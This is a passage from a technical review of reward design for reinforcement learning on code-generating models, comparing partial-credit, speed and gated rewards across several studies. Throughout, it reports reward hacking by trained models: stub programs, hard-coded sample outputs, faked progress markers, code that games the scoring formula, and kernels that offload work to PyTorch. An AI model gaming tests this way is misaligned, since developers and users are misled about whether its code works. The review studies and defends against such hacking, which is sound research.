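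GRPO can also make it harder for a model to stop writing stubs. Suppose 31 of the 32 programs for a problem are stubs and one is an honest attempt. The attempt earns 0.8 more than a stub if it passes and only 0.2 less if it crashes. But after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantage is +5.6 for a pass and −5.6 for a crash. Training then favours honest attempts on average only if they pass more often than they crash, whatever the value of b. In this example, the break-even ratio rises from one pass for every four crashes to one pass for every crash.

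Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave up on partial credit. To get training started in Fortran and OCaml, they instead added advice about common mistakes in the language to the training prompts. Before training, 0.09% of the model's Fortran programs passed. If all the problems were equally hard, about one in every 35 groups of 32 programs would contain a correct one. That was enough for the model to learn from, and its Fortran score on LiveCodeBench rose from 0% to 15%, even without the advice in the test prompts. Two smaller models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

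### Credit for each test passed

Rewarding programs for the share of tests they pass gives most stubs less reward, since printing a fixed string usually passes few tests. But if every answer is yes or no, for example, a program that always prints "yes" may pass half the tests.

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a pass-rate reward with a pass-or-fail reward in otherwise identical runs. They trained three models with GRPO and one of them also with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

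| Model and algorithm | One attempt, pass or fail | One attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, pass or fail | 16 attempts, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

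Partial credit made little difference to single-attempt scores, except for Qwen3-4B, whose score it lowered. Partial credit also lowered the 16-attempt score by about two points in all four comparisons. With the DeepSeek model under GRPO, it sped up learning at first, but the pass-or-fail run caught up. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division amplifies the advantage of partly correct programs while fully correct ones are scarce, which fits the algebra in the previous section.

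The reward did provide more feedback. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three distinct values. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that the feedback was misleading because the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A median function with the right method but an off-by-one index error might pass only the empty-list test, even though changing a single character would fix it. They also tried giving harder tests more weight, but that did not help either.

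Partial credit seems more useful when the model cannot solve any of the tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training on such tasks with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Training that rewarded the share of tests passed stalled after about 100 updates, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. But when training then switched to the pass-or-fail reward, the model learned to solve the tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues tested a similar switch a third of the way through training and found no clear benefit, but their models could probably solve many of the problems from the start.

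Their result does not rule out better designs. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes VeRPO, another reward based on partial success, which raised the average single-attempt score on four benchmarks from 52.33% under ordinary GRPO to 55.86%. *RefineRL* (2026) counts only the tests passed before the first failure, divides that count by the total number of tests, and squares the result. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 to the reward and passing the last adds 0.19, so a program gains little from easy early tests. The reward also depends on the order of the tests, so the one-line median stub that passes only the empty-list test earns nothing unless that test comes first.

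Models rewarded for the share of tests they pass sometimes cheat. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 programs from one such model, which found signs of hacking in 60 (8.6%). Of these, 56 contained hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, much like the programs in *Agnostics*, and four gave a constant or similarly trivial answer. The hacking barely affected the benchmark score, since 59 of the 60 programs failed every hidden test. Training could still have encouraged it if the tests used for the reward included the samples, but we can't tell from the count alone how much of the hacking the reward caused.

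### Larger rewards for getting part of the way

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, propose a much more generous reward for failing programs. They found that about a quarter of failures in their benchmark printed nothing, and that a frequent cause was a program that computed a value and never printed it. A pass-or-fail reward treats this small omission like a syntax error. Their reward for Python programs rises in steps:

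- 0 for a program with a syntax error
- 0.2 for valid syntax
- 0.4 for running without an error
- 0.6 for printing anything at all
- 0.6 plus 0.4 times the share of tests passed

The step meant to encourage the model to add a missing print statement also gives 0.6 to a program that only prints "0". Honest attempts earn more than this stub on average only if the model produces more than 1.5 full passes for every syntax error, assuming its other attempts print wrong answers and pass no tests. The complete reward gives a weight of 0.6 to these steps and 0.4 to a security score from Bandit, a tool that looks for risky patterns in Python code. Bandit finds nothing to flag in the stub, so the stub's score rises to 0.76 out of 1.

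Sijwali and Saha tested their system only in a pilot with 20 problems per model. The starting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on example solutions, wrote valid syntax for 9 of the 20. Three versions trained further with PPO wrote valid syntax for 3, 5 and 12. The version that reached 12 also passed at least one test on one problem, and no other model passed any. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge that a single problem is very little evidence, and they have not yet run their planned comparison with a pass-or-fail reward. The reported average rewards are also hard to reconcile with the reward steps. Valid syntax on 9 of 20 problems should by itself bring the starting model's average to at least 0.45, but the reported figure is 0.40.

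A generous middle reward seems to have worked better for a stronger model. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix code that does not compile. A patch earned 0.5 if the code then compiled, and 1 if a second language model also judged the patch equivalent to a developer's repair. An agent can make code compile by commenting out the faulty line, so they also tried rewarding compilation alone. With that reward, the share of patches that compiled jumped early and then fell back, and the share of correct repairs did not improve. Rewarding only correct repairs also did harm, because the agent became worse at managing and ending its work.

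With the 0.5 in place, accuracy reached about 48%, and adding scores for individual steps raised it to 53%. The untrained agent repaired 38.5% of cases correctly. With b at 0.5, honest repairs are worth attempting if they succeed more often than they fail to compile. About 30% of attempts earned the middle reward during training. If the untrained agent had a similar share, about 31% of its attempts failed to compile, and it would have narrowly met this condition. This estimate is rough because Li, Su and colleagues removed the easiest cases from the training set.

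### Printed progress markers

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, rewarded programs for partial progress. Their agent, based on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote programs that trained machine-learning models for competitions on the website Kaggle. Many early programs could not load the data, so the researchers added print statements that reported when a program had imported its libraries, loaded the data, built a model, trained it and run it on the test data. A program that failed completely scored −10, and each of these messages found in the output added 0.1. A program that produced a valid submission received its competition score, usually between −1 and 1.

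If the agent wrote these print statements itself, it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything. Yang and colleagues instead had a frozen copy of the original model insert them after the agent had finished its program. Training never rewards this copy for producing more markers, so it does not learn to fake them. However, the scoring script searches everything the program prints, so an agent that happened to produce the right phrases could still print them from its own code. Markers containing a random code, chosen after the agent finishes writing, would prevent this.

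At first, faking progress would have scored higher on average than attempting the task, even though success was worth about ten points more than failure. A program that printed all five markers and then failed would score −9.5. Yang and colleagues chose tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid submission in 128 attempts. A model that succeeded once in 128 attempts, with a competition score of 0.5, and otherwise got no further than importing its libraries would average about −9.8.

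Yang and colleagues compared training with and without the markers on three example tasks, using a score that excluded the credit for markers. With the markers, scores rose faster and levelled off sooner, and on one task a run without them never produced a valid submission. Fake markers could not have raised this score, so the comparison is better evidence than a rising reward would be. Removing partial credit would not have prevented all hacking. When only the competition score counted, an agent that was supposed to learn to pick out the emotional phrase in a tweet instead coded the scoring formula and searched the test input for the phrase that scored best.

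### A guaranteed gap between failure and success

Jing and colleagues' reward, RLPF, leaves an explicit gap between failing programs, which score at most 0.10, and correct ones, which score at least 0.15. They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks that ask for a faster version of a given program, and tested it on 306 others.

| Training reward | Correct programs (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.1 |
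| Full RLPF reward | 54.6 |
| Without partial credit for failures | 39.5 |
| Without the bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5 |
| Without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9 |
| Running time only | 37.9 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 |

Removing the partial credit lowered the score by 15 points. Removing either of two small speed bonuses, which failing programs could not earn, lowered it almost as much. A plain correctness reward with no partial credit reached 50.0%. Jing and colleagues trained each version once, and they caution that the results cannot show that any one component is necessary. For each version they also kept the checkpoint with the highest smoothed training reward, which would favour a model that had learned to exploit that reward.

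They do not report a search for stubs, but their failure counts give some evidence of how common stubs were. A model that had learned to collect the 0.10 would produce many programs that run but give wrong answers. At most 49 of the 306 test programs from the full version can have failed in this way, compared with up to 93 under the correctness-only reward. One likely reason is that the prompt includes a working baseline program, and copying it unchanged earns at least 0.15, more than a stub would. The copied code would be correct, though no improvement on the baseline. Most programming tasks don't include a working solution, so a model usually wouldn't have this alternative to a stub.

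The gap does not ensure that attempting a correct program pays better than writing a stub, because an attempt can also end at the bottom of the scale. If a success earns S, the best-paid failure earns b and the worst failure earns nothing, the earlier condition becomes

p/c > b/(S − b)

where c is now the chance of the worst failure. The table applies it to the rewards above. The figures for *SecureCodeRL* leave out the security score, and those for the progress markers measure every reward from the floor of −10.

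| Reward | Best failure (b) | Success (S) | Successes needed per worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress markers (Yang and colleagues), competition score of 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.05 |
| RLPF, program that closes two thirds of the speed gap | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| *Agnostics* | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Compile repair (Li, Su and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| *SecureCodeRL* | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| RLPF, correct but no faster than the baseline | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2 |

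Success gets a higher reward than failure in every row of the table, but the success rate needed to make an honest attempt worthwhile varies fortyfold. RLPF is near both ends of that range, depending on how fast the resulting program is. A much faster program is well worth the risk of failure, whereas a correct but slow one gains only 0.05 over a stub, and attempting it risks losing 0.10. Under standard GRPO, even a wide reward gap stops helping once nearly every program in a group is a stub.

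Of the designs in the table, only *Agnostics* provides direct evidence about stubs, because Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues read training outputs and found them. Li, Su and colleagues showed that a compile-only reward failed to improve repairs, which tests the shortcut they were worried about but not the 0.5 reward itself. Yang and colleagues took the sensible precaution of having a separate model insert progress markers, but they did not compare this with letting the agent insert its own. *SecureCodeRL*'s steps remain a proposal, and only indirect counts support the claim that RLPF's staircase resists stubs.

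To remove the incentive, a developer has to make sure a stub earns no more than a crash. One way is to score a few stubs before training, including an empty program, one that prints a fixed string and one that copies the sample outputs. Programs would then get partial credit only if they scored higher than all of these stubs. A model could still find a stub the developer had not thought of. Training would also stall again on the hardest tasks, where real attempts score no higher than the stubs.

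## Controlled comparisons of ways to combine speed with correctness

When the extra reward is for speed, developers can avoid rewarding stubs by using a correctness gate, which gives the speed reward only to correct programs. Alternatively, they can add a bounded speed term to the correctness reward and rely on the bound to limit the reward for stubs. Chambon and colleagues compared these choices by training the same model on the same problems for the same number of updates, changing only how the reward combined correctness with speed.

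### Ranking programs against human solutions

The comparison needed problems on which programs differ measurably in speed. Chambon and colleagues started from 12,275 competitive-programming problems in DeepMind Code Contests, a public collection. The original tests were too short for this purpose. They took 0.088 seconds on average on the problems used in the experiments, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change which program looked faster.

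A language model therefore wrote programs to generate much larger test inputs, and the researchers kept a new test only if human solutions agreed on its answer. Cleaning the data left 2,723 problems. The running times of human solutions varied enough to separate fast from slow on 1,302 of these, and the researchers used 1,000 for training and 302 for testing.

They measured speed by comparison with human solutions to the same problem. On each test, a program gets a percentile among the human running times, where 0% is the fastest and 100% the slowest. A program that ranks at 10%, 20% and 60% on three tests averages 30%. To evaluate a trained model, they then ranked this average among the averages of the human solutions, which gives two main measures:

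- p100 is the percentage of the model's answers that are correct, at any speed.
- p30 is the percentage that are correct and also rank in the fastest 30% of human solutions.

During training, the reward uses three signals. The correctness signal c is 1 if the program passes every correctness test and 0 otherwise. The speed gate g is 1 if the program is fast enough and 0 otherwise. The speed quality q is a grade between 0 (best) and 1 (worst).

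Chambon and colleagues tried the main reward designs with two definitions of "fast enough". In the time-limit version, they kept only tests that human solutions finish in under 2 seconds on average. They ran the program on these tests with a tight time limit, set g to 1 if at most 10% of the tests timed out, and set q to the share that timed out. In the ranking version, g is 1 if the program's average percentile is in the top 30%, and q is that percentile.

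### Five rewards and their results

The five designs differ mainly in what a fast but wrong program can earn.

- Speed only ignores correctness.
- An additive blend sums the correctness and speed signals.
- Multitask training treats correctness and speed as separate objectives, so no single advantage combines them.
- A two-gate reward gives −1 to every wrong program and between 0 and 1 to a correct one, depending on its speed.
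- A collapsed reward gives full marks only to programs that are both correct and fast enough.

Each design has a binary form, which uses g, and a bucketed form, which sorts q into a few buckets. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 updates. The first row comes from training with a reward for correctness alone, using the same enlarged set of tests.

| Reward | Time limit, p100 | Time limit, p30 | Ranking, p100 | Ranking, p30 |
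|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9 | 9.3 | 46.9 | 9.3 |
| Collapsed, binary | 46.9 | 17.4 | 46.2 | 19.1 |
| Collapsed, bucketed | 46.2 | 13.6 | 45.6 | 18.6 |
| Two-gate, binary | 45.7 | 14.9 | 47.6 | 17.8 |
| Two-gate, bucketed | 46.6 | 10.6 | 47.1 | 15.5 |
| Additive, binary | 39.1 | 13.7 | 35.8 | 15.1 |
| Additive, bucketed | 42.2 | 11.3 | 39.5 | 15.0 |
| Multitask, binary | 38.0 | 12.5 | 30.3 | 13.6 |
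| Multitask, bucketed | 41.2 | 10.2 | 39.8 | 16.0 |
| Speed only, either form | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The binary collapsed reward roughly doubled p30 and barely changed correctness. The binary additive blend also raised p30, but p100 fell by 8 points in one version and 11 in the other, even though the blend's speed term was capped.

Chambon and colleagues pooled the differences between repeated training runs to estimate how much scores vary by chance. For a single run of this model, the 95% margin is ±1.4 points for p100 and ±1.1 points for p30. The margins for the difference between two runs are √2 times as large, about 2.0 and 1.6 points. The loss of correctness under the additive blends far exceeds these margins. The 0.5-point lead of the binary over the bucketed collapsed reward in the ranking version is within them and could be due to chance, as could the 1.3-point lead of the collapsed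 over the two-gate reward.

Dividing p30 by p100 gives the share of correct programs that are also fast. In the ranking version, this share is 42% for the binary additive blend, 41% for the binary collapsed reward and 20% for correctness alone. Correct programs were therefore about as likely to be fast under the blend as under the collapsed reward. The blend's p30 was lower because the model wrote fewer correct programs.

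### Did fast but wrong programs cause the loss?

Chambon and colleagues infer from the scores that rewarding programs that are fast but wrong caused the loss. A direct test would be to count such programs during training and check whether they became more common as their reward accumulated.

When only speed earned a reward, the model ended up writing no correct programs. This is good indirect evidence that it had found ways to be fast without solving the problem. For example, a program that exits immediately would meet any time limit.

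The two-gate reward allows a closer comparison. Suppose the additive blend weights its two signals equally and ranges from −1 to 1. A correct, fast program then gets 1, a correct, slow one gets 0, and a wrong, slow one gets −1. A binary two-gate reward that gives 0 to correct, slow programs would assign the same three values. The two rewards would differ only for a wrong but fast program, which gets 0 from the blend and −1 from the two-gate reward. In the experiments, p100 was 39.1 and 35.8 with the blend, and 45.7 and 47.6 with the two-gate reward. If the weights were close to equal, most of this gap comes from the blend's higher reward for wrong but fast programs.

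### Why a gate works where a small term does not

In a simple example, a model can write a median function in two ways. A careful version sorts the whole list, is correct with probability p, and is too slow to earn a speed reward. A hasty version reads only a sample of the list, is correct with a lower probability p′, and is always fast. A correct program earns 1 and a fast one earns an extra w.

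With an additive blend, the careful version averages p and the hasty one averages p′ + w. The hasty version pays better when

w > p − p′

With a correctness gate, the hasty version earns the extra w only when it is correct, so it averages p′(1 + w). It pays better when

w > (p − p′)/p′

The first threshold depends on the difference between the two success rates, and the second depends on their ratio. These invented figures show why this distinction matters.

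| Problem | Careful version correct (p) | Hasty version correct (p′) | Blend favours haste if w exceeds | Gate favours haste if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Hard, with a stub instead | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | no value is large enough |

A blend and a gate are almost equally safe on easy problems. On hard problems, a blend becomes dangerous at very small values of w, as a reward for compiling does, because p is small and p − p′ can never be larger than p. A gate automatically reduces the speed reward on these problems, since programs are rarely correct and only correct ones receive it.

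By this reasoning, a collapsed reward should be riskier than a two-gate one, because a careful program earns nothing if it is slow. Very strict speed requirements did lower p100. It fell to 39.2 with a collapsed reward that based its time limits on the best 20% of human solutions. Three other collapsed rewards set a separate limit for each test, at a fixed percentile of the human times on that test. Different human solutions are often fast on different tests, so a program could have to match a combination of times that few or no human solutions achieve. Chambon and colleagues stopped these three runs halfway because too many groups had identical rewards. At that point p100 was between 31.0 and 35.5, compared with 42.9 and 40.9 for two other speed rewards at the same stage.

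The top-30% ranking requirement caused no such loss, although fewer than half of the model's correct programs met it even at the end of training. The calculation does not predict this. One possible reason is that on many problems the model could make a correct program faster without making it more likely to be wrong.

The ranking requirement also wasted little additional sampling. With correctness-only training on the original tests, 25% of batches provided no learning signal. The larger tests raised that share to 28%, and the ranking requirement raised it to 32%.

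### Why shrinking the speed range did not help

A developer worried about correctness might keep the gate and also give speed less weight. Chambon and colleagues tested this with a continuous two-gate reward, which uses the exact percentile. Wrong programs always earned −1. Correct programs earned between 0 and 1 in the first run (50/50), between 0.33 and 1 in the second (66/33), and between 0.5 and 1 in the third (75/25). The names describe how the full range from −1 to 1 is split between correctness and speed.

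| Split between correctness and speed | p100 | p50 | p30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 47.6 | 24.3 | 12.7 |
| 66/33 | 47.1 | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| 75/25 | 46.4 | 21.4 | 10.4 |

p50 is defined like p30, but for the faster half of human solutions. Correctness fell slightly as speed counted for less, though the decline is small enough to be chance. The gate had already removed the reward for wrong programs, so a smaller range for the speed reward could not reduce it further. p30 also dropped, and at 75/25 it was only 1.1 points above the correctness-only result, a difference that could be chance.

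The advantages in a single group show how the speed signal weakens. Suppose a group of 16 programs has four correct programs that rank at 20%, four correct programs that rank at 60%, four fast wrong programs, and four slow wrong programs. As in the experiments, each advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward. The additive blend here weights speed and correctness equally, and the binary two-gate reward gives 0 to slow correct programs.

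| Reward | Correct, ranks at 20% | Correct, ranks at 60% | Wrong, fast | Wrong, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, binary | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Two-gate, binary | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Two-gate, continuous, 50/50 | +1.00 | +0.60 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Two-gate, continuous, 75/25 | +1.00 | +0.80 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Additive, binary | +1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Under the 75/25 reward, fast correct programs get an advantage only 0.2 larger than slow correct ones, so the update mostly reinforces correctness. Under the binary collapsed reward, the gap is 2.0. The blend gives slow correct programs and fast wrong ones the same advantage, so training does not favor the correct ones.

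### Coarse rewards and noisy clocks

Finer speed grades gave worse results, even though they carry more information. In the ranking version of the two-gate reward, p30 was 17.8 with a binary speed signal, 15.5 with buckets and 12.7 with the exact percentile. Chambon and colleagues suggest that coarse steps filter out timing noise. For example, a program that ranks at 10% on one run and 13% on the next gets the same binary reward.

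Timing noise probably doesn't explain the whole result. The noise that remained on the isolated cluster, about 3 points, changes the continuous 50/50 reward by only 0.03, compared with 0.4 for the difference between programs at 20% and 60%. Shrinking the speed range still lowered p30, even though it shrinks timing noise and real speed differences in the same proportion. The size of the difference in reward between fast and slow programs therefore seems to matter too, and a binary gate makes that difference as large as possible. Near the gate's threshold, however, a small timing error can turn a full reward into none.

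Another explanation is that a model trained to reach the top 30% does well on a measure of the top 30%. This can't fully explain the result, since binary rewards also did best in the time-limit version, where the gate does not use rankings. A separate set of 16 runs partly replicates the result, with eight models trained with the top-30% gate and eight with a graded ranking reward, each under slightly different timing corrections. On p10, the share of answers that are correct and in the fastest 10%, the gated models had a consistent but modest lead, averaging between 0.8 and 3.2 points depending on the correction used in scoring.

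Chambon and colleagues tried rewarding correct programs according to their average running time in seconds, on a linear and a logarithmic scale. Of the approaches compared, using raw running time gave the least benefit relative to its drawbacks.

| Tests and reward | p100 | p30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests, correctness only | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Original tests, linear time | 44.9 | 8.3 |
| Original tests, logarithmic time | 43.2 | 8.3 |
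| Larger tests, correctness only | 46.9 | 9.3 |
| Larger tests, linear time | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| Larger tests, logarithmic time | 42.5 | 11.1 |

Speed rewards changed almost nothing on the original tests, as expected when most programs finish too quickly for their runtimes to be distinguished. On the larger tests, they improved p30 slightly but lowered correctness by about 4 points, despite the correctness gate. Using a linear or a logarithmic scale made little difference. The continuous ranking reward was also gated and graded, but it kept p100 at 47.6. This may be because a rank among human solutions is comparable across problems while a runtime in seconds is not, though no experiment isolated this explanation.

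The isolated cluster was important because timings on the training machines were nearly useless. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, 14.1% of answers from a correctness-only model passed on those machines, compared with 11.2% from a model trained for speed. When the same answers were run on the cluster, the speed-trained model did better, with 0.56% passing compared with 0.28%. Chambon and colleagues also tried to train seven models with local timings, but all the runs crashed, mainly from lack of memory. It is therefore still unknown how a model would behave after learning from such noisy timings.

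A constant error in the timings is much less harmful. In the 16 runs with different timing corrections, p100 varied by no more than 2.5 points among models with the same type of reward. GRPO compares programs timed at about the same moment, so an error that affects all of them equally largely cancels out.

### Larger models

The additive blend did much less damage to a stronger model. In the two versions, CWM 32B, an open model from Meta with 32 billion parameters, scored 68.7 and 68.3 on p100 with the binary blend, compared with 70.5 and 70.2 with the binary collapsed reward. On p30, it scored 29.5 and 31.0 with the blend, and 30.1 and 30.9 with the collapsed reward. The difference in correctness is barely larger than the margin for chance, and there is no clear difference in speed. This fits the earlier inequality. A model that usually solves a problem loses more by writing fast, wrong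 code, so the same speed term gives it less incentive to do so.

Qwen 2.5 32B is a reason for caution about collapsed rewards.

| Reward for Qwen 2.5 32B | p100 | p30 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, larger tests | 60.0 | 14.2 |
| Collapsed, binary, ranking | 55.7 | 24.2 |
| Collapsed, binary, time limit | 48.2 | 19.2 |
| Two-gate, bucketed, ranking | 59.6 | 21.8 |

Here the collapsed rewards reduced correctness by 4 and 12 points, while the two-gate reward kept nearly all of the correctness and most of the gain in speed. The fairer baseline for the ranking reward is the correctness-only model trained on the same larger tests, because that comparison separates the effect of the reward from that of better data. Chambon and colleagues instead emphasise that the ranking reward beat a correctness-only model trained on the original tests, which scored 54.8. They did not estimate the variation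 between runs for this model, but a 12-point drop is far larger than the chance variation they saw in the other two.

Correctness also fell slightly on LiveCodeBench, whose problems came from a different source. CWM 32B solved 53.9% of them when trained with the collapsed ranking reward and 55.2% when trained for correctness alone on the same training tests. The loss was 2.4 points on medium problems and 1.1 on hard ones. With only a few hundred test problems, the overall difference is too small to be sure of.

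The speed gains were real but often came from superficial changes. Chambon and colleagues had another language model compare the fastest programs from CWM 32B trained with and without the speed reward. Among the pairs it could classify, the speed-trained model won 47% by reading and writing data faster, 34% through small tweaks such as tighter loops, and only 13% through running time that grew more slowly with input size. The speed-trained models also tended to remove class wrappers and other interface code, which benchmarks expect but which slows programs down. The training tests accepted the stripped programs, so a correctness gate based on those tests could not discourage this.

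### An additive reward in practice

Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, used an additive reward to train a model that revises an existing program over several rounds. The model sees a program and its measured performance, writes a new version, and receives the weighted sum of three terms. The first is 1 if the answer has the required format and −1 if not. The second depends on correctness before and after the revision:

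- 1 for turning a failing program into a correct one
- 0.5 for keeping a correct program correct
- −0.5 for leaving a failing program failing
- −1 for breaking a correct program

The third rewards efficiency. If E_in is the running time or memory use of the old program and E_out that of the new one, the term is

tanh((E_in − E_out) / (E_in + ε))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. A program that finishes instantly gets about 0.76, and one that takes twice as long as before gets about −0.76.

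The efficiency term does not depend on whether the program is correct. Correctness is worth 1.5 points whatever state the old program was in, while the efficiency term differs by 1.52 between a program that finishes instantly and one that takes twice as long as the original. With equal weights, a wrong program that stops at once would score slightly more than a correct one that takes twice as long as the original, assuming the sandbox records a failing program's actual running time. The bound on the efficiency term prevents extreme rewards but leaves the term large enough to cancel the reward for correctness. A lower weight on efficiency would make such cases rarer.

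Du and colleagues report that over repeated revisions the model's share of tasks solved rose from 47% to 62%, and its efficiency score relative to human programs rose from 31% to 45%. However, Chambon and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the share of solutions slower than every human reference also rose, from 0.33% to 7.33%. With 300 test tasks, that would be an increase from 1 task to 22.

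This increase does not by itself show reward hacking. The model solved about 45 more tasks, a gain of 15 points, and some of the very slow programs may be first successes on tasks it previously failed, which would be an improvement. *Afterburner* mainly compares GRPO with two other training methods, so it does not show whether a gated reward would have produced fewer slow programs.

### Loosening the speed requirement

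A collapsed reward depends on how demanding its tests are. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) varied this by giving a program a reward of 1 if it passed every test whose input was shorter than 10ᵏ characters, and 0 otherwise. When k is 2, the reward covers only tiny inputs, and a brute-force program can earn it. Higher values of k add larger inputs, and the strictest reward uses every test. They trained separate models for k from 2 to 6 and for the full set, then evaluated all of them on the full tests of LiveCodeBench.

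On hard problems, the 32-billion-parameter models solved nearly the same share whichever reward they had trained on, but they failed in different ways. Models trained on loose rewards more often ran out of time or memory, while those trained on strict rewards more often gave wrong answers or crashed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same pattern already appeared on medium problems. It seems to occur on problems near the limit of what a model can solve.

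A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug, which would make the loose models look better than they are. Zheng and colleagues therefore reran these programs with 100 times the usual time limit, and 16% to 40% then passed. They used a language model and manual checks to judge the programs that still ran out of time or memory, and then reclassified 5% to 32% of the original resource failures as wrong. The tradeoff between wrong answers and resource failures remained.

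These results help explain why correctness can fall even when wrong programs never receive a reward. Near the limit of its ability, a model asked for an efficient algorithm tries something harder and makes more mistakes. A measure that ignores speed, such as p100, counts those mistakes but gives the model no credit for writing fewer brute-force programs. On the full tests, the additional mistakes and the reduction in brute-force programs roughly cancel out.

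Zheng and colleagues also used the loosely trained model to correct the strict one without further training. They subtracted the weights of the loose model from those of the strict model and moved the strict model further in that direction:

θ_new = θ_strict + s(θ_strict − θ_loose)

where θ stands for all the weights of a model and s sets how far to go. With s equal to 1, on the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved, the new model's programs were on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.27. On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, the average was 1.30.

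The share of hard problems solved stayed almost flat up to an s of 0.5. Above that it fell, because the model reached its output limit before giving a usable answer. Like stricter training, the method reduces resource failures but increases wrong answers. It requires two models trained from the same starting point, with rewards that differ only in how easy they are to exploit. A developer who knows the exploit well enough to arrange this could often fix the tests instead, though the method avoids another training run.

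### Gates for GPU kernels

A gate has to define correctness as well as check it. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write Triton kernels, where a program can return the right output without doing the work in Triton. Their gate consists of several checks:

- A rule-based syntax check looks for the marker that every Triton kernel must carry.
- A second set of rules checks that the program actually calls its kernel, and flags programs that hand the main computation to PyTorch, the library that the kernel is supposed to replace.
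- A large language model judges whether the kernel does the required computation, and looks for hard-coded results and kernels that merely copy their input.
- The program must compile and match the reference output on five random inputs.

A program gets a reward only if it passes all of these checks. Its correctness reward is then 1, and its speed reward is its speedup, capped at 2. Woo and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of the two rewards and tested each model on the 100 single-operation tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels. The figures are the percentages of tasks with at least one success in ten attempts.

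| Weight on correctness | Weight on speed | Correct | At least as fast as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 68 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 68 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 70 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 75 | 31 |
| 1 | 0 | 70 | 35 |

The most informative row is speed-only, where the model solved 65% of tasks, close to the 70% for correctness alone. In the competitive programming experiments, a model rewarded only for speed solved nothing. The tasks, models and training lengths all differ, but the obvious reason for the gap is the gate, which gave wrong kernels no reward for speed. The mixtures show little pattern. With 100 tasks and one run each, differences of a few points mean little, and adding speed to the reward did not clearly make kernels faster.

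Woo and colleagues preferred a version in which the model writes a plan and then the code, with a different reward for each. The plan earned the speed reward, with its updates scaled down to a tenth, and the code earned the correctness reward. They argue that correct code should not receive less reward because it follows a slow plan. This version solved 78% of tasks correctly, and on 36% its code was at least as fast as the reference.

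When they rewarded the code for speed as well, the figures were 78% and 33%. The choice of reward for the code therefore didn't affect correctness and changed the speed result by only three tasks. The speed-only run in the table also rewarded both parts for speed, with 65% correct. The main difference between those two runs is that the 78% run updated the plan more slowly, which probably explains more of the improvement than dividing the rewards does. Consistent with this, correctness fell to 71% when the plan's updates had their full weight.

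The verifiers matter more than any of these weightings. The table compares results with all the checks to results without the checks on what the kernel does. The trained model learned basic Triton from examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

| Model and tasks | Correct, full checks (%) | Correct, without functional checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton, single operations | 57 | 87 |
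| Woo and colleagues, single operations | 78 | 81 |
| AutoTriton, combined operations | 1 | 94 |
| Woo and colleagues, before reinforcement learning, combined operations | 13 | 67 |
| Woo and colleagues, after reinforcement learning, combined operations | 23 | 77 |

Woo and colleagues can fairly claim that their model rarely cheats on single operations. On tasks that combine several operations, it still often wrote programs that passed the output tests but failed the full checks, mostly because PyTorch did part of the work. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rates on the output tests and the full checks by 10 points each, so the gap between them stayed the same. The model had trained only on single operations, where the gate penalised this use of PyTorch, and it did not learn to avoid the shortcut on the harder tasks. A second version, which started from examples written by a different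 model, had a gap of only 7 points after reinforcement learning, but its gap was only 12 points beforehand.

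## Ablations and design evidence on coverage rewards

A rule that flags PyTorch use can only accept or reject a program, whereas line coverage and runtime coverage give a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the job the model's code does.

### Tests that run code without checking it

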